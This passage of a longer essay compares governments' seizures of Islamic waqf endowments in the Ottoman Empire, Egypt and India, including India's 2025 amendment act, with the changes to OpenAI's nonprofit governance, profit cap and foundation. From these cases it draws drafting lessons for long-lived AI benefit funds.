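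These reforms came too late for most of the old waqfs. By the nineteenth century, so many people had seen managers and tenants take waqf assets for themselves that the waqf's sacred reputation no longer protected it much, and governments found it much easier to take over the property.

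## State takeover of waqfs in the Ottoman Empire, Egypt and India

Rulers had wanted waqf property for centuries before they managed to keep it. In Egypt before Ottoman rule, the judges who stopped the Mamluk soldier-sultans from keeping it were defending religious law, but they also had an interest in the outcome, because endowments paid for the mosques and colleges where many of them had studied and taught.

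Mehmed II turned waqf villages into state land, partly to pay for an unusually large programme of public building. The reaction was strong enough to affect the struggle for the throne when he died in 1481. His son Bayezid II won and could return the villages fairly easily, because the land still produced rent and only the recipient had to change. If Mehmed had sold the villages, Bayezid would have had to take them from their new owners.

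Rulers usually avoided admitting that they were taking sacred property. They claimed that a particular waqf had never been valid, for instance because its founder had endowed state land. Sometimes this was true. Officials who had taken public land would put it into a waqf to make their ownership look respectable, which Kuran calls "asset laundering". After conquering Egypt in 1517, the Ottomans put its waqfs under loyal judges and required documents proving that each one was legitimate, which allowed officials in Istanbul to claim substantial properties. This probably provoked less resistance than Mehmed's mass seizure, because people who ran waqfs with good papers had little reason to help those without.

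### What changed by the nineteenth century

The dates of the takeovers fit only part of Kuran's explanation, which is that waqfs had lost their legitimacy and looked useless to a modern city. Complaints about drains and street lighting grew loud in the middle of the nineteenth century, after Egypt's ruler had taken endowed farmland in 1812 and the Ottoman sultan had begun to centralise waqfs in 1826. Corruption was old enough to have weakened public support by then, but nobody measured what people thought of waqfs in 1600 or 1800, so the decline is hard to date.

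Force may explain the timing better than lost legitimacy does. In 1811 Muhammad Ali, the governor of Egypt, invited the leading Mamluks to Cairo's citadel, where his soldiers killed them. He took the waqf land the next year. In June 1826 Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the Janissaries, an infantry corps that had overthrown his reforming cousin Selim III with the approval of senior clerics. Within months he set up a new waqf administration. Each ruler had just removed the armed group most able to resist him. Lost legitimacy could still have mattered, because even a ruler who can crush opposition would rather face less of it.

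Both men wanted modern armies and were short of money. They also wanted to weaken the clergy, who could oppose changes to law and education more freely if they lived on endowment income rather than a government salary.

European governments added pressure because, according to Kuran, waqfs closed so much desirable property to their citizens. The region's new city governments could take over waqf property if they paid compensation. This made it easier to widen roads, but it also let well-connected people, including European residents, use confiscation for private ends.

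### The Ottoman ministry and the Turkish directorate

Some histories date the Ottoman takeover to 1826 and others to 1840. Mahmud created an office for imperial waqfs in 1826 and gradually put other waqfs under it, and the government made the office a full ministry in 1840.

Between those dates, the reform edict of 1839 promised the sultan's subjects secure ownership of their private property. Placing property in a waqf had once made it safer, but after 1839 endowed property was arguably less safe than private property.

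The reformers also wanted a single treasury to collect the empire's revenue. The treasury took over taxes that many villages had paid to waqfs and gave the ministry a smaller allowance in return. The government was spending heavily on its army, palaces and parades, and after 1854 it also had to pay interest on foreign loans. Because the treasury mixed waqf money with its other revenue, it is hard to say which of these a given endowment paid for. A judge could check a dishonest manager's accounts against the founder's deed, but no deed covered the treasury's accounts.

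Managers had been stealing, and a central office could check accounts that a local judge had no time to read. Pooling also allowed rich endowments to pay for repairs to poor ones, which the founders' instructions had often prevented. Mismanagement was a good argument for reform, but it does not explain why the treasury needed to hold the funds. A government that wanted only better oversight and pooled repairs could have audited the managers and kept any surplus for charity, much as Parliament later did with London's parish charities. The Ottoman reformers instead gave a government that was running out of money access to the income.

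On 3 March 1924 the new Turkish Republic abolished the ministry that handled religious law and endowments, and gave the endowments to a Directorate General of Foundations. The directorate now looks after about 18,500 historic buildings and 67,000 other properties. In 2017 it owned 58.5% of VakıfBank, a large commercial bank, and the government was considering a law to transfer the stake, worth about $2.5 billion. An independent trustee might have challenged the plan in court, but the directorate was part of the government that was considering it.

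The foundations of Turkey's Christian and Jewish minorities fared worse. In 1936 the government required them to file lists of what they owned. Decades later, courts decided that the lists had fixed what the foundations could own, so the state could take property they had acquired since. An Armenian Protestant foundation lost a children's camp at Tuzla, near Istanbul, this way in the 1980s and recovered it only in 2015, after protesters occupied the site. A drafter who requires a fund to publish a list of its assets should therefore say that omitting an asset from the list does not affect who owns it.

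### Egypt from Muhammad Ali to Nasser

Muhammad Ali began by taxing endowed farmland. In 1809 he exiled Umar Makram, a religious leader who had helped bring him to power, for opposing his taxes. In 1812 he took much of the land and promised to support the mosques from his treasury, so clerics who had lived on rents now depended on him to keep that promise.

Egypt opened a central department for waqfs in 1835, closed it three years later and reopened it in 1851. Muhammad Ali's successors, including Ismail in the 1860s, used it to extend the state's control over the remaining waqfs.

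The army officers who overthrew Egypt's monarchy in 1952 nationalised the waqfs in stages. That year they abolished family waqfs and gave the property to the living beneficiaries. In 1953 they let the minister of endowments redirect the income of charitable waqfs regardless of the purpose the founder had chosen. In 1957 they transferred waqf farmland to the land-reform agency in exchange for government bonds. Short accounts often reduce these steps to a single nationalisation by Gamal Abdel Nasser in 1952.

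The case for the 1952 law was fairly strong. A family waqf's income passed to more descendants in each generation, until many shares were tiny and nobody had much reason to invest in the land. The officers gave the property to people who could use or sell it.

The 1953 law also addressed a real problem, that waqf purposes were fixed forever, but it mostly left the solution to a minister, who did not have to choose a purpose close to the founder's. Exchanging land for bonds is the hardest measure to defend as a cure for mismanagement, because an owner of badly run land can hire a better manager. The bonds left the charities with a fixed income, and inflation could reduce its value, as Turgot had described two centuries earlier.

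The takeover also changed what the beneficiaries could say. Endowments had let al-Azhar, a mosque and university in Cairo, keep some distance from Egypt's rulers, so its preachers could criticise them. Once the state controlled the income, preachers were in effect its employees. Scholars at al-Azhar gave religious arguments for Nasser's socialism and his struggle with Israel, and later for Anwar Sadat's peace treaty. Some may have sincerely changed their minds, but it is suspicious that their opinions changed when the president did. An AI fund that pays for safety research or journalism could face the same problem if a government gained control of its budget, even if every grant continued.

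Egypt's waqfs were easy to seize because most of their wealth was farmland inside one country. A fund that holds shares in an AI company could divide them among trustees in several countries and let the remaining trustees replace any that a government took over. This would protect the fund from a government without power over the company, but the company's home state could still block its dividends or cancel the shares.

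### India's Waqf (Amendment) Act 2025

India has about 872,000 waqf properties covering more than 3.8 million acres, according to ThePrint's *Govt's waqf registration portal UMEED turns 1* (2026). Only the armed forces and the railways hold more land. Under a 1995 law, a waqf board in each state supervises the managers, and special tribunals settle disputes. Parliament amended that law in April 2025 after a bitter debate, by 288 votes to 232 in the lower house.

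*The Waqf (Amendment) Act, 2025* (Gazette of India, 2025) gave managers of registered waqfs six months to file details of their property on a central website, and a tribunal could allow up to six months more. A manager who does not file can go to prison for up to six months. The Act also requires a written deed for new waqfs. This ends *waqf by user*, under which land could become a waqf through long use, for example as a mosque or graveyard. Waqfs by user that were already registered keep their status unless the land is in dispute or belongs to the government.

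State governments now nominate the members of the waqf boards, some of whom used to be elected. Each board must have two non-Muslim members, not counting any who sit because of their office. As worded, the Act reserves only four of a board's eleven seats for Muslims, and ten of the 22 on the Central Waqf Council, which advises the national government.

The most contested change concerns land that the government says it owns. Government property cannot be a waqf, even if a board previously recorded it as one. When ownership is unclear, the state government can appoint a senior official to decide, and the land stops counting as a waqf until the official reports. Parliament set no deadline for the report. It also removed section 40 of the old law, which had let boards decide whether a property was a waqf.

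### The government's case

The Press Information Bureau's *The Waqf (Amendment) Bill, 2025 Explained* lists illegal occupation, poor accounts and too many lawsuits as problems. It also describes a farmer in Tamil Nadu who could not sell his land to repay a loan for his daughter's wedding because the waqf board claimed his whole village, and about 600 Christian families in Kerala who are fighting a similar claim.

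These are serious complaints, and boards should not have been judges of their own claims. But the government's figures do not show how common the problem was. Only eight of 30 states and territories supplied data on section 40, and they reported 515 properties. If the others had used the power at the same rate, the total would be about 1,900, or 0.2% of all waqf properties. Twenty-five states and territories reported 5,973 government properties that boards had declared waqf, or about 0.7% of all waqf properties. But these counts do not measure land area, and one disputed claim in Karnataka covered 15,000 acres.

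The government also caused some of the mismanagement. State governments were responsible for surveying waqf land, but the Bureau complains that surveys had not begun in Gujarat and Uttarakhand, and that one ordered in Uttar Pradesh in 2014 was still unfinished. In 2006, the Sachar Committee, an official inquiry whose report the ministry says it consulted, also found that government bodies were among those occupying waqf land.

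Several of the Act's provisions do address mismanagement. Boards must publish audit reports, anyone who loses in a tribunal can appeal to the High Court within 90 days, and a person removed for corruption cannot manage a waqf again. Waqf property that was sold illegally now returns to the original waqf, whereas before it went to the board. This last rule is worth copying in any AI fund that has a supervisor, since a supervisor that keeps what it recovers has a reason to find fault.

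Mismanagement is a weak justification for letting the government choose the boards' members or letting an official decide whether the official's own government owns the land, because neither would make a manager keep better accounts.

### The objection that it is capture

Opponents argued that the Act would let the government take over waqf property. Chronicle India's *SC's Interim Order on Waqf (Amendment) Act, 2025* explains that they relied on Article 26 of the constitution, which protects the right of religious communities to manage their own affairs. SabrangIndia's *Understanding the Supreme Court's Interim Intervention in the Waqf Amendments, 2025* (2025) adds that the state controls waqfs more tightly than Hindu temples.

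This comparison is only partly right. Tamil Nadu, for example, has a government department that closely supervises temples and their money, but the law requires its officials to be Hindu. The Press Information Bureau answers that non-Muslims also deal with waqfs as tenants, donors and opponents in court, and that the boards' work is largely financial. That is a reasonable argument for including some outsiders, but it does not explain why the state should choose everyone else on the board.

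The registration rules can also cause a waqf to lose its land. If the district's revenue official reports that land in a new application is in dispute, the board cannot register that land until a court has decided who owns it. But after the Act's first six months, an unregistered waqf cannot bring a lawsuit unless the court accepts its excuse for the delay. The ordinary time limit for recovering land, usually twelve years, also now applies to waqfs, which used to be exempt. An occupier could therefore keep the land by raising a dispute and waiting for the time limit to pass.

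### The Supreme Court's orders

On 15 September 2025 the Supreme Court declined to suspend the whole Act but suspended some provisions until it could decide whether the Act was constitutional. The table follows the summary in Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Waqf Amendment Act, 2025*.

| Rule in the Act | Interim order |
|---|---|
| A founder must have practised Islam for at least five years | Suspended until officials make rules for proving it |
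| Land loses waqf status while an official investigates the government's claim | Suspended |
| The official's decision changes the land records | Suspended; a tribunal must decide who owns the land |
| Non-Muslims may sit on boards and the Central Council | Allowed, up to three of 11 board members and four of 22 Council members |
| Waqf by user ends for land not already registered | Left in force |
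| Unregistered waqfs cannot normally sue | Left in force |

The judges held that courts, not revenue officers, should decide questions of ownership. Live Law (2025) reported that the waqf keeps the land while a case continues. Its manager may not sell or lease the land to anyone else during that time. This protects both sides, since neither the government nor the manager can dispose of the property before the dispute is settled.

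The judges were less sympathetic about registration. They said managers had had 102 years to register, because the law had required it since 1923. They also noted that people without a deed could have registered by describing the waqf's origins as far as they knew them. That is fair criticism of managers who never tried, but Parliament had just removed this option, so new applicants can't use it. According to The Leaflet's *Supreme Court refuses to stay Waqf (Amendment) Act in entirety*, the judges called the fear that the government would grab waqf-by-user land unfounded.

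Nine months later, the minister responsible, Kiren Rijiju, said that unregistered properties "will likely end up with the government". No clause in the Act transfers them to the government, but a waqf that cannot sue may still lose its land.

### The register

When the main deadline passed in December 2025, managers had started entries for about 517,000 properties and officials had approved about 217,000, according to Outlook India's *Government Closes Waqf Upload Window With 5.17 Lakh Entries* (2025). The government disputed reports that only 27% had been uploaded, partly because the two sides were counting different things: 27% was roughly the share that officials had approved. By 8 June 2026, officials had approved 543,597 entries, or 62% of the total, according to ThePrint. They had sent back 85,738 for correction, and about 106,000 properties did not appear at all.

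The reasons for the gap varied. The website crashed repeatedly, and some managers could not work out how to use it. In West Bengal, where the state government opposed the Act, officials had approved only 716 properties by the December deadline. The party behind the Act won the state election in May 2026, and by 8 June the number of approved properties was 86,222, so lost paperwork cannot have been the main obstacle there. The speed of the approvals also raises doubts about how carefully anyone checked the properties.

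Elsewhere the checks were strict. Authorities in Uttar Pradesh cancelled 31,328 registrations, mostly because plot numbers or land areas did not match government records. A state minister said only properties with valid records would remain waqf. Shrivastava objects in *UMEED portal and the crisis of trust* that the government's previous database contained only 1,083 deeds for all those properties, yet communities now have to prove that their land does not belong to the government. Officials may never have scanned the other deeds, so the figure does not show how many exist. But when the government's records are this thin, a mismatch with them is weak evidence that a waqf is invalid.

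The courts are still dealing with the consequences. In July 2026 the Supreme Court left in place the Kerala High Court's restrictions on the state's waqf board but removed a requirement that the board work under a senior civil servant (Hindustan Times, *Supreme Court refuses to stay Kerala HC curbs on Waqf Board*, 2026). In August the board asked for four more months to upload about 25,000 properties (Hindustan Times, *SC seeks Centre reply on Kerala Waqf Board plea*, 2026). On 3 November the Supreme Court set the main hearing on the Act for 21 January 2027, with written arguments due by the end of December 2026 (The New Indian Express, *SC to hear pleas challenging Waqf (Amendment) Act's validity*, 2026).

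Good records would have protected many of these waqfs better than their sacred status did. The Ottomans had asked for documents in Egypt five centuries earlier, and in both cases the government asking stood to gain if a deed was missing. An AI fund should keep proof that the company owned the shares and had the power to give them away, with copies held by people outside the company and the government. A future government might argue that the company never fully owned what it gave, because it built its technology with public money or on other people's work.

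The Act does not apply to a trust that a Muslim creates under another law for a similar purpose, so a new founder in India who distrusts the waqf boards can choose an ordinary charitable trust. Someone who endowed a graveyard in 1750 had no such choice, and the present manager cannot make it for the founder. A commitment meant to last for centuries could let its trustees, with a court's approval, move the assets into a different legal form with the same purpose if a government took control of the body that supervised the trustees.

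## OpenAI: from a cap on profits to a foundation's shareholding

Rulers took waqf property from managers who wanted to keep it, whereas OpenAI's own directors approved the agreements that changed its promise to humanity. The stated purpose has changed much less than the terms for paying anyone. When OpenAI applied for tax exemption as a charity, it told the US tax authority that it would advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", according to Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. Its assets at the time included a $10 million loan from Sam Altman, a founding director who is now chief executive. OpenAI was living on loans and gifts and had no profits to share, so its founders stated a purpose without a way of paying for it.

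### The pledge to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI feared that a race between developers would leave no time for safety work, and it could slow the race by dropping out. The pledge also fits the mission, which under the Charter is fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps someone else build AGI that benefits everyone.

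The drafters left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and gave only an example of a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To apply it, OpenAI's directors would have to estimate the chances of a rival that kept its best work secret, then decide whether the rival's values were good enough. The pledge also assumes a clear leader. If three companies are each about two years from AGI, none is close before the others, so the pledge doesn't require any of them to stop.

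These difficulties are no longer remote. Not for Private Gain reported in September 2026 that Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he was right, any rival of similar strength was also inside the two-year window, and the directors needed to judge whether that rival qualified.

Altman's new principles, published that April, do not mention stepping aside (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). They describe OpenAI working with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. That may be a better plan for a field with several leaders, but the Charter is still on OpenAI's website with its pledge to step aside intact. A reader can't tell which document the directors would follow.

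### The cap on investors' profits

By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power. OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money but limited how much they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If the investment produced $5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, this surplus would be far larger than what it owed to investors and staff.

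The cap was also meant to affect how the company behaved. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that shareholders with limited returns would have less incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

Other rules protected the nonprofit's judgement. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake in the company. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payments to investors and staff. Every investor signed documents, with a large warning box at the top, accepting that the company's duty to the Charter came before their returns.

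The founders also separated the purpose from the means, which is good practice because it helps a court know what it may change. They said they were legally and personally committed to the mission but "may update our implementation as the world changes". Unfortunately, the cap, the one term that would have moved large sums to the public, was part of the implementation, so the founders had reserved the right to change it. A drafter who copies this distinction should make the public's share of the money part of the purpose.

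The cap did not stay at 100 times for long. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post that collects the evidence, explains that OpenAI negotiated a separate limit with each later investor, and that Altman said in 2021 that the multiple had fallen to single digits. A lower multiple left more for the nonprofit, but by 2023 a rule change had provided for the original cap to rise over time, which would leave the nonprofit less. The public was supposed to receive the surplus but could not track its size.

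### What the nonprofit exchanged in 2025

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped claims on its profits with ordinary shares. *OpenAI completes its for-profit recapitalization* reports that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new OpenAI Group and a *warrant*, a right to more shares if the company grows enough. Microsoft received about 27%. *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public* explains that investors could now earn unlimited returns, which made it easier for OpenAI to raise money and eventually list on a stock exchange.

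As a simplified calculation, suppose the company is worth *V* and the capped claims of investors and staff total *K*. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would get *V* − *K*, or nothing if *V* was smaller than *K*. Under the new terms, it gets 0.26*V*. The two are equal when *V* = *K*/0.74, or about $676 billion if *K* is $500 billion. Above that value, the nonprofit gets less than it would have under the old terms.

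| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | Nothing | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $850 billion | $350 billion | $221 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The company was worth about $500 billion at the time of the exchange. In May 2026, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* put its value at $850 billion, so on these assumptions it passed the break-even point within seven months.

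The result depends heavily on *K*, which is not public. The best clue is a December 2024 report in The Information, which put the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, including Microsoft, at about $100 billion (summarised in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). If nobody else had a claim, the break-even value would be only $135 billion, and the nonprofit would have given up a claim worth $400 billion for a stake worth $130 billion. Later investors and staff did have claims, so *K* was higher. If it was $1 trillion, the old terms would have been better for the nonprofit only if OpenAI were worth more than about $1.35 trillion.

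The warrant improves the new terms a little. At the end of 2025 the Foundation's shares were worth $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Counting the rights at that value raises the Foundation's holding to the equivalent of about 31% of the company, and the break-even for a *K* of $500 billion to about $724 billion.

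The table also favors the new terms by treating the company's future value as known. Suppose OpenAI had an even chance of ending up worth $100 billion or $900 billion. Its average value would be $500 billion, so the 26% stake under the new terms would be worth $130 billion on average. The old terms would have paid nothing in the bad case and $400 billion in the good one, or $200 billion on average. If the two possible values were $400 billion and $600 billion, the new terms would still average $130 billion, but the old terms would average only $50 billion. Few companies have a more uncertain future than OpenAI, and that uncertainty made the old claim worth more.

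The old claim did have a serious weakness, because every new investor with a capped claim would be paid before the nonprofit. Raising $40 billion with a cap of nine times would have added as much as $360 billion to *K*, so the company could have sold much of the surplus it had promised to the public without breaking any promise. New shares also dilute the Foundation's 26%, but an outsider can check a percentage far more easily than private contracts.

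Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, makes the best argument for the exchange in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). He emphasised that the Foundation now has a direct path to large resources before AGI arrives. Under the cap, it might have waited decades for its first payment. Money for retraining workers or preparing for dangerous uses of AI is probably worth more before AI causes disruption than after. Not for Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, accepts that spending sooner is a benefit, but says the cap also limited investors' influence if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful.

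Both points are right, but for different futures. The Foundation gained most if OpenAI does moderately well and lost most if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy, the case the cap was written for. The Windfall Clause, by contrast, takes a larger share of profits as they grow.

### Microsoft's AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, under a licence that covered only technology developed before AGI. If OpenAI achieved its main goal of building AGI, its largest commercial partner would have no right to it. This protected the public indirectly, since a nonprofit would then control the most valuable technology in the world. But it also meant that a great deal of money depended on how AGI was defined.

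The Charter's definition of AGI, which turns on most economically valuable work, was too loose for that purpose. The companies tried several replacements.

| Date | Test for AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Charter's general definition | Whether Microsoft could use the technology at all |
| 2023 | Systems able to earn the early investors' maximum profits, about $100 billion | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
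| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | Azure exclusivity, Microsoft's access to research methods, and the sharing of revenue |
| April 2026 | None | Nothing |

The 2023 test replaced a dispute about intelligence with one about money, which is easier to measure, but it had little to do with AGI. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in November 2026. A company of that size could earn $100 billion over a decade or two by selling ordinary software. It could also build an astonishing system and make no profit because it spent all its income on computers. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The test also depended on whether the systems *could* earn the money, so the parties would have had to argue about a forecast.

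An expert panel can consider more than profit, but it still needs a definition of AGI. Its members would also have faced heavy pressure, because their verdict could have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, the panel could also end Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods before their 2030 limit. But the same agreement left little of the original protection, because it gave Microsoft rights to models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI.

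The companies abandoned the trigger six months later. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with the total capped. Microsoft stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI. It kept its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider.

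Two companies with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake therefore gave up on defining AGI and settled for dates and a sum of money. If the 2025 terms had still applied when Altman predicted AGI within months, his prediction would have looked like the start of a contract dispute. A benefit commitment that depends on AGI would have the same problem, and the party representing the public would be poorer and less determined than either company. It would be safer to tie the commitment to a date, a share price or a published profit figure, and to mention AGI only when explaining the commitment's purpose.

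The clause may have served humanity, but it belonged to OpenAI and Microsoft. They were free to trade it for other things they wanted, and the public had no say in its removal.

### The agreement with California

The attorneys general of California and Delaware were the only outsiders with real power over the 2025 exchange. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but it changed the plan after the two offices intervened. The main terms are in the California Attorney General's short *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed the day before the exchange.

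The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through Class N stock, which gives its holder the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of action, including changing the mission, selling the company or its main assets, and issuing new shares that can vote for directors.

All of this lasts only "so long as" the Foundation holds the Class N shares, and the Foundation's own board can decide to give them up. The directors could have a respectable reason to do so. If stock-market investors would pay 10% more for a company whose directors they could elect, surrendering control would add about $14 billion to the value of the Foundation's other shares. The directors could argue that $14 billion of grants would do more for humanity than the right to choose a board. The same argument led to the Barnes collection's move, except that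 the money came from Philadelphia charities instead of investors.

The attorney general would normally hear about such a plan in advance, because the Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a cut in the Class N rights. The list doesn't mention surrendering the shares, but that would almost certainly count as a change of control. The 21 days begin only when the notice contains all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. These provisions are worth copying.

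The period is only three weeks, though, about a third of the sixty days that the model American law allows for changes to small funds. California's office spent a year and a half on the restructuring, but it would have just those three weeks to assess a sale of the company, unless it could show that the notice was incomplete.

The memorandum also does not explicitly give the attorney general the power to refuse. It refers to the cost of "making the determination", which suggests that the office expected to reach a decision, and it reserves all the attorney general's existing rights. An attorney general who objected would have to persuade a judge to stop the transaction before the notice period ended. A clause saying that no change takes effect until the attorney general consents or a court approves it would have put that burden on OpenAI.

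Neither side can end the memorandum alone, but the two can end it together in writing, without a court hearing or public notice. A future attorney general who wanted OpenAI to stay in California might make major concessions. The memorandum already reflects the state's interest in jobs. It mentions the company's contribution to California's economy several times and requires 21 days' notice for moving a headquarters out of the state, the same as for changing the mission.

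The Charter is also less protected than it appears. OpenAI Group must publish the Charter "as published" at a web address that OpenAI controls. The memorandum describes the Charter as containing the principles the company "will use", but it doesn't attach a copy or include a rule about amendments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states more directly that the company will use those principles to carry out the mission. A drafter who wants to preserve a text should attach a dated copy.

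Directors must consider only the mission on "safety and security issues," but it is unclear whether this rule covers the pledge to help a rival. If stopping work to avoid a dangerous race is a safety issue, the directors must ignore the cost to investors, but if it is a business decision, they can consider that cost, which would be among the largest possible. Not for Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security issues."

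OpenAI Group must give the Foundation free access to staff, research and AI models that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation decides. This clause is unusually well drafted for a long life because it doesn't list the tools of 2025, so it should still make sense when those tools are obsolete.

The memorandum contains no rule about how much the Foundation must give away. The Foundation's directors must pursue the charitable purpose, and OpenAI Group must publish an annual report on progress towards the mission. But the Foundation could spend almost nothing for years, or keep all its wealth in OpenAI shares, without breaching any specific term.

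Delaware's conditions are similar. Its attorney general, elected by a state of about a million people, legally represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits formed there. In OpenAI's case, the department identifies them as "all of humanity". The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the transaction. California's memorandum also relied on the exchange being financially fair to the nonprofit. Neither office's public terms include the figure for *K* that others would need to check that fairness.

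### A very large endowment and small grants

The tax filing behind the $167 billion figure, which the New York Times reported in December 2026, also showed about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations for 2025. The grants equalled about 0.025% of the assets.

That ratio is misleading, because the Foundation had owned the shares for only about nine weeks. The nonprofit's giving had also grown about sixteenfold from the $2.6 million of grants that OpenAI reported in its 2023 tax return. Most of the 2025 money went to local groups for work such as training young people in technology and supporting veterans' mental health, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). These are decent causes, but any company's charitable arm could have chosen them.

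The Foundation's record in 2026 is a fairer test. In March it pledged to grant at least $1 billion, partly to soften the effects of the job losses the company expects AI to cause (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). By December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars (金融界, a Chinese financial site, 2026, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*). American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their assets a year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion.

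A new charity has good reasons to start slowly. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and a handful of people would probably waste much of $8 billion. Its shares are also harder to sell than those of a listed company. But these reasons are temporary. The shares alone gained about $10 billion in the last two months of 2025, roughly 250 times what the Foundation gave away all year. At that rate the Foundation would grow richer every year even with a large grants programme, and the two states' conditions don't specify how much wealth is enough.

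A payout rate that rose over time would suit this case better than a fixed 5%. The Foundation could have promised to distribute 1% in 2026, 3% in 2028 and 5% from 2030, with any missed amount carried forward. Its directors would have had time to hire staff, and the attorneys general would have had a number to check payouts against.

The Foundation also has nearly all its assets in OpenAI. There is a good argument for this, because if OpenAI's technology displaces millions of workers, the shares will probably be very valuable just when the workers need help. But a rival's technology could displace the same workers while OpenAI's shares fell. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's revenue had not grown in the two months to the end of November 2026 and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. A fund for humanity ought to do well if AI does well, whichever company wins,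 and the Foundation could get closer to that by exchanging some of its shares for stakes in other firms.

### Whether the Foundation is independent

Critics object more to the near-total overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's than to the Foundation's size. At the start, the only director not on both boards was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

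The 2019 rules barred people with such conflicts from voting, while the 2025 conditions rely mostly on training. Directors who serve on both boards must attend an annual session on their separate duties, delivered by outside lawyers and the company's compliance officer. Training may help directors who are confused about their duties, but it does little to stop those who understand them from favoring the company.

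Not for Private Gain also objects that two directors appointed to both boards in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to feature on its website. It adds that by September the Foundation had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for overseeing the company. It also cites Taylor's testimony that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) found similar worries about independence among other charities.

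The critics also worry that the company will use the Foundation's money for its own purposes. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute corporate funds. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have contributed, the Foundation saved the company money.

OpenAI has made a proposal that could cost the Foundation far more. It has suggested that AI developers each give the US government a 5% stake, but has not said where its own shares would come from. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to 5% of the enlarged company, the Foundation's 26% would fall to 24.7%, a loss of about $7 billion at the value in the tax filing. If the Foundation gave the whole 5% itself, it would lose about $27 billion and the other shareholders would lose nothing. That would be capture by both a company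 and a state, though the Foundation's directors might describe it as a gift to the public.

Critics also object that OpenAI dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return. The change matters as a sign of priorities, but its legal effect is probably small. The tax return only summarises the mission, while the California memorandum defines it as the one in the certificate of incorporation. Delaware's description of that mission still refers to "safe development". Directors must also put the mission first on safety questions, which is a far more specific requirement than the word "safely".

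In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025), OpenAI defended the restructuring on the grounds that the nonprofit would keep its authority and gain a stake worth over $100 billion. Its lawyers have also argued that OpenAI could not compete with Google DeepMind without raising money on normal terms. If that is true, keeping the cap might have meant that OpenAI never produced the surplus reserved for the nonprofit.

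Some evidence suggests that the Foundation's powers are real. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by requesting more information, and that nobody at the company had resisted. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, which appears to satisfy the condition that a second director serve only on the Foundation's board.

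OpenAI's strongest argument is that the Foundation now has far more money than any plausible charity would have had in 2025. The critics have the better argument on independence, because two independent directors can ask awkward questions but cannot outvote the rest. The most useful reform would be to require that directors who sit only on the Foundation's board decide any matter in which the Foundation's interests differ from the company's, which is close to the rule OpenAI adopted in 2019.

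### Musk's lawsuit

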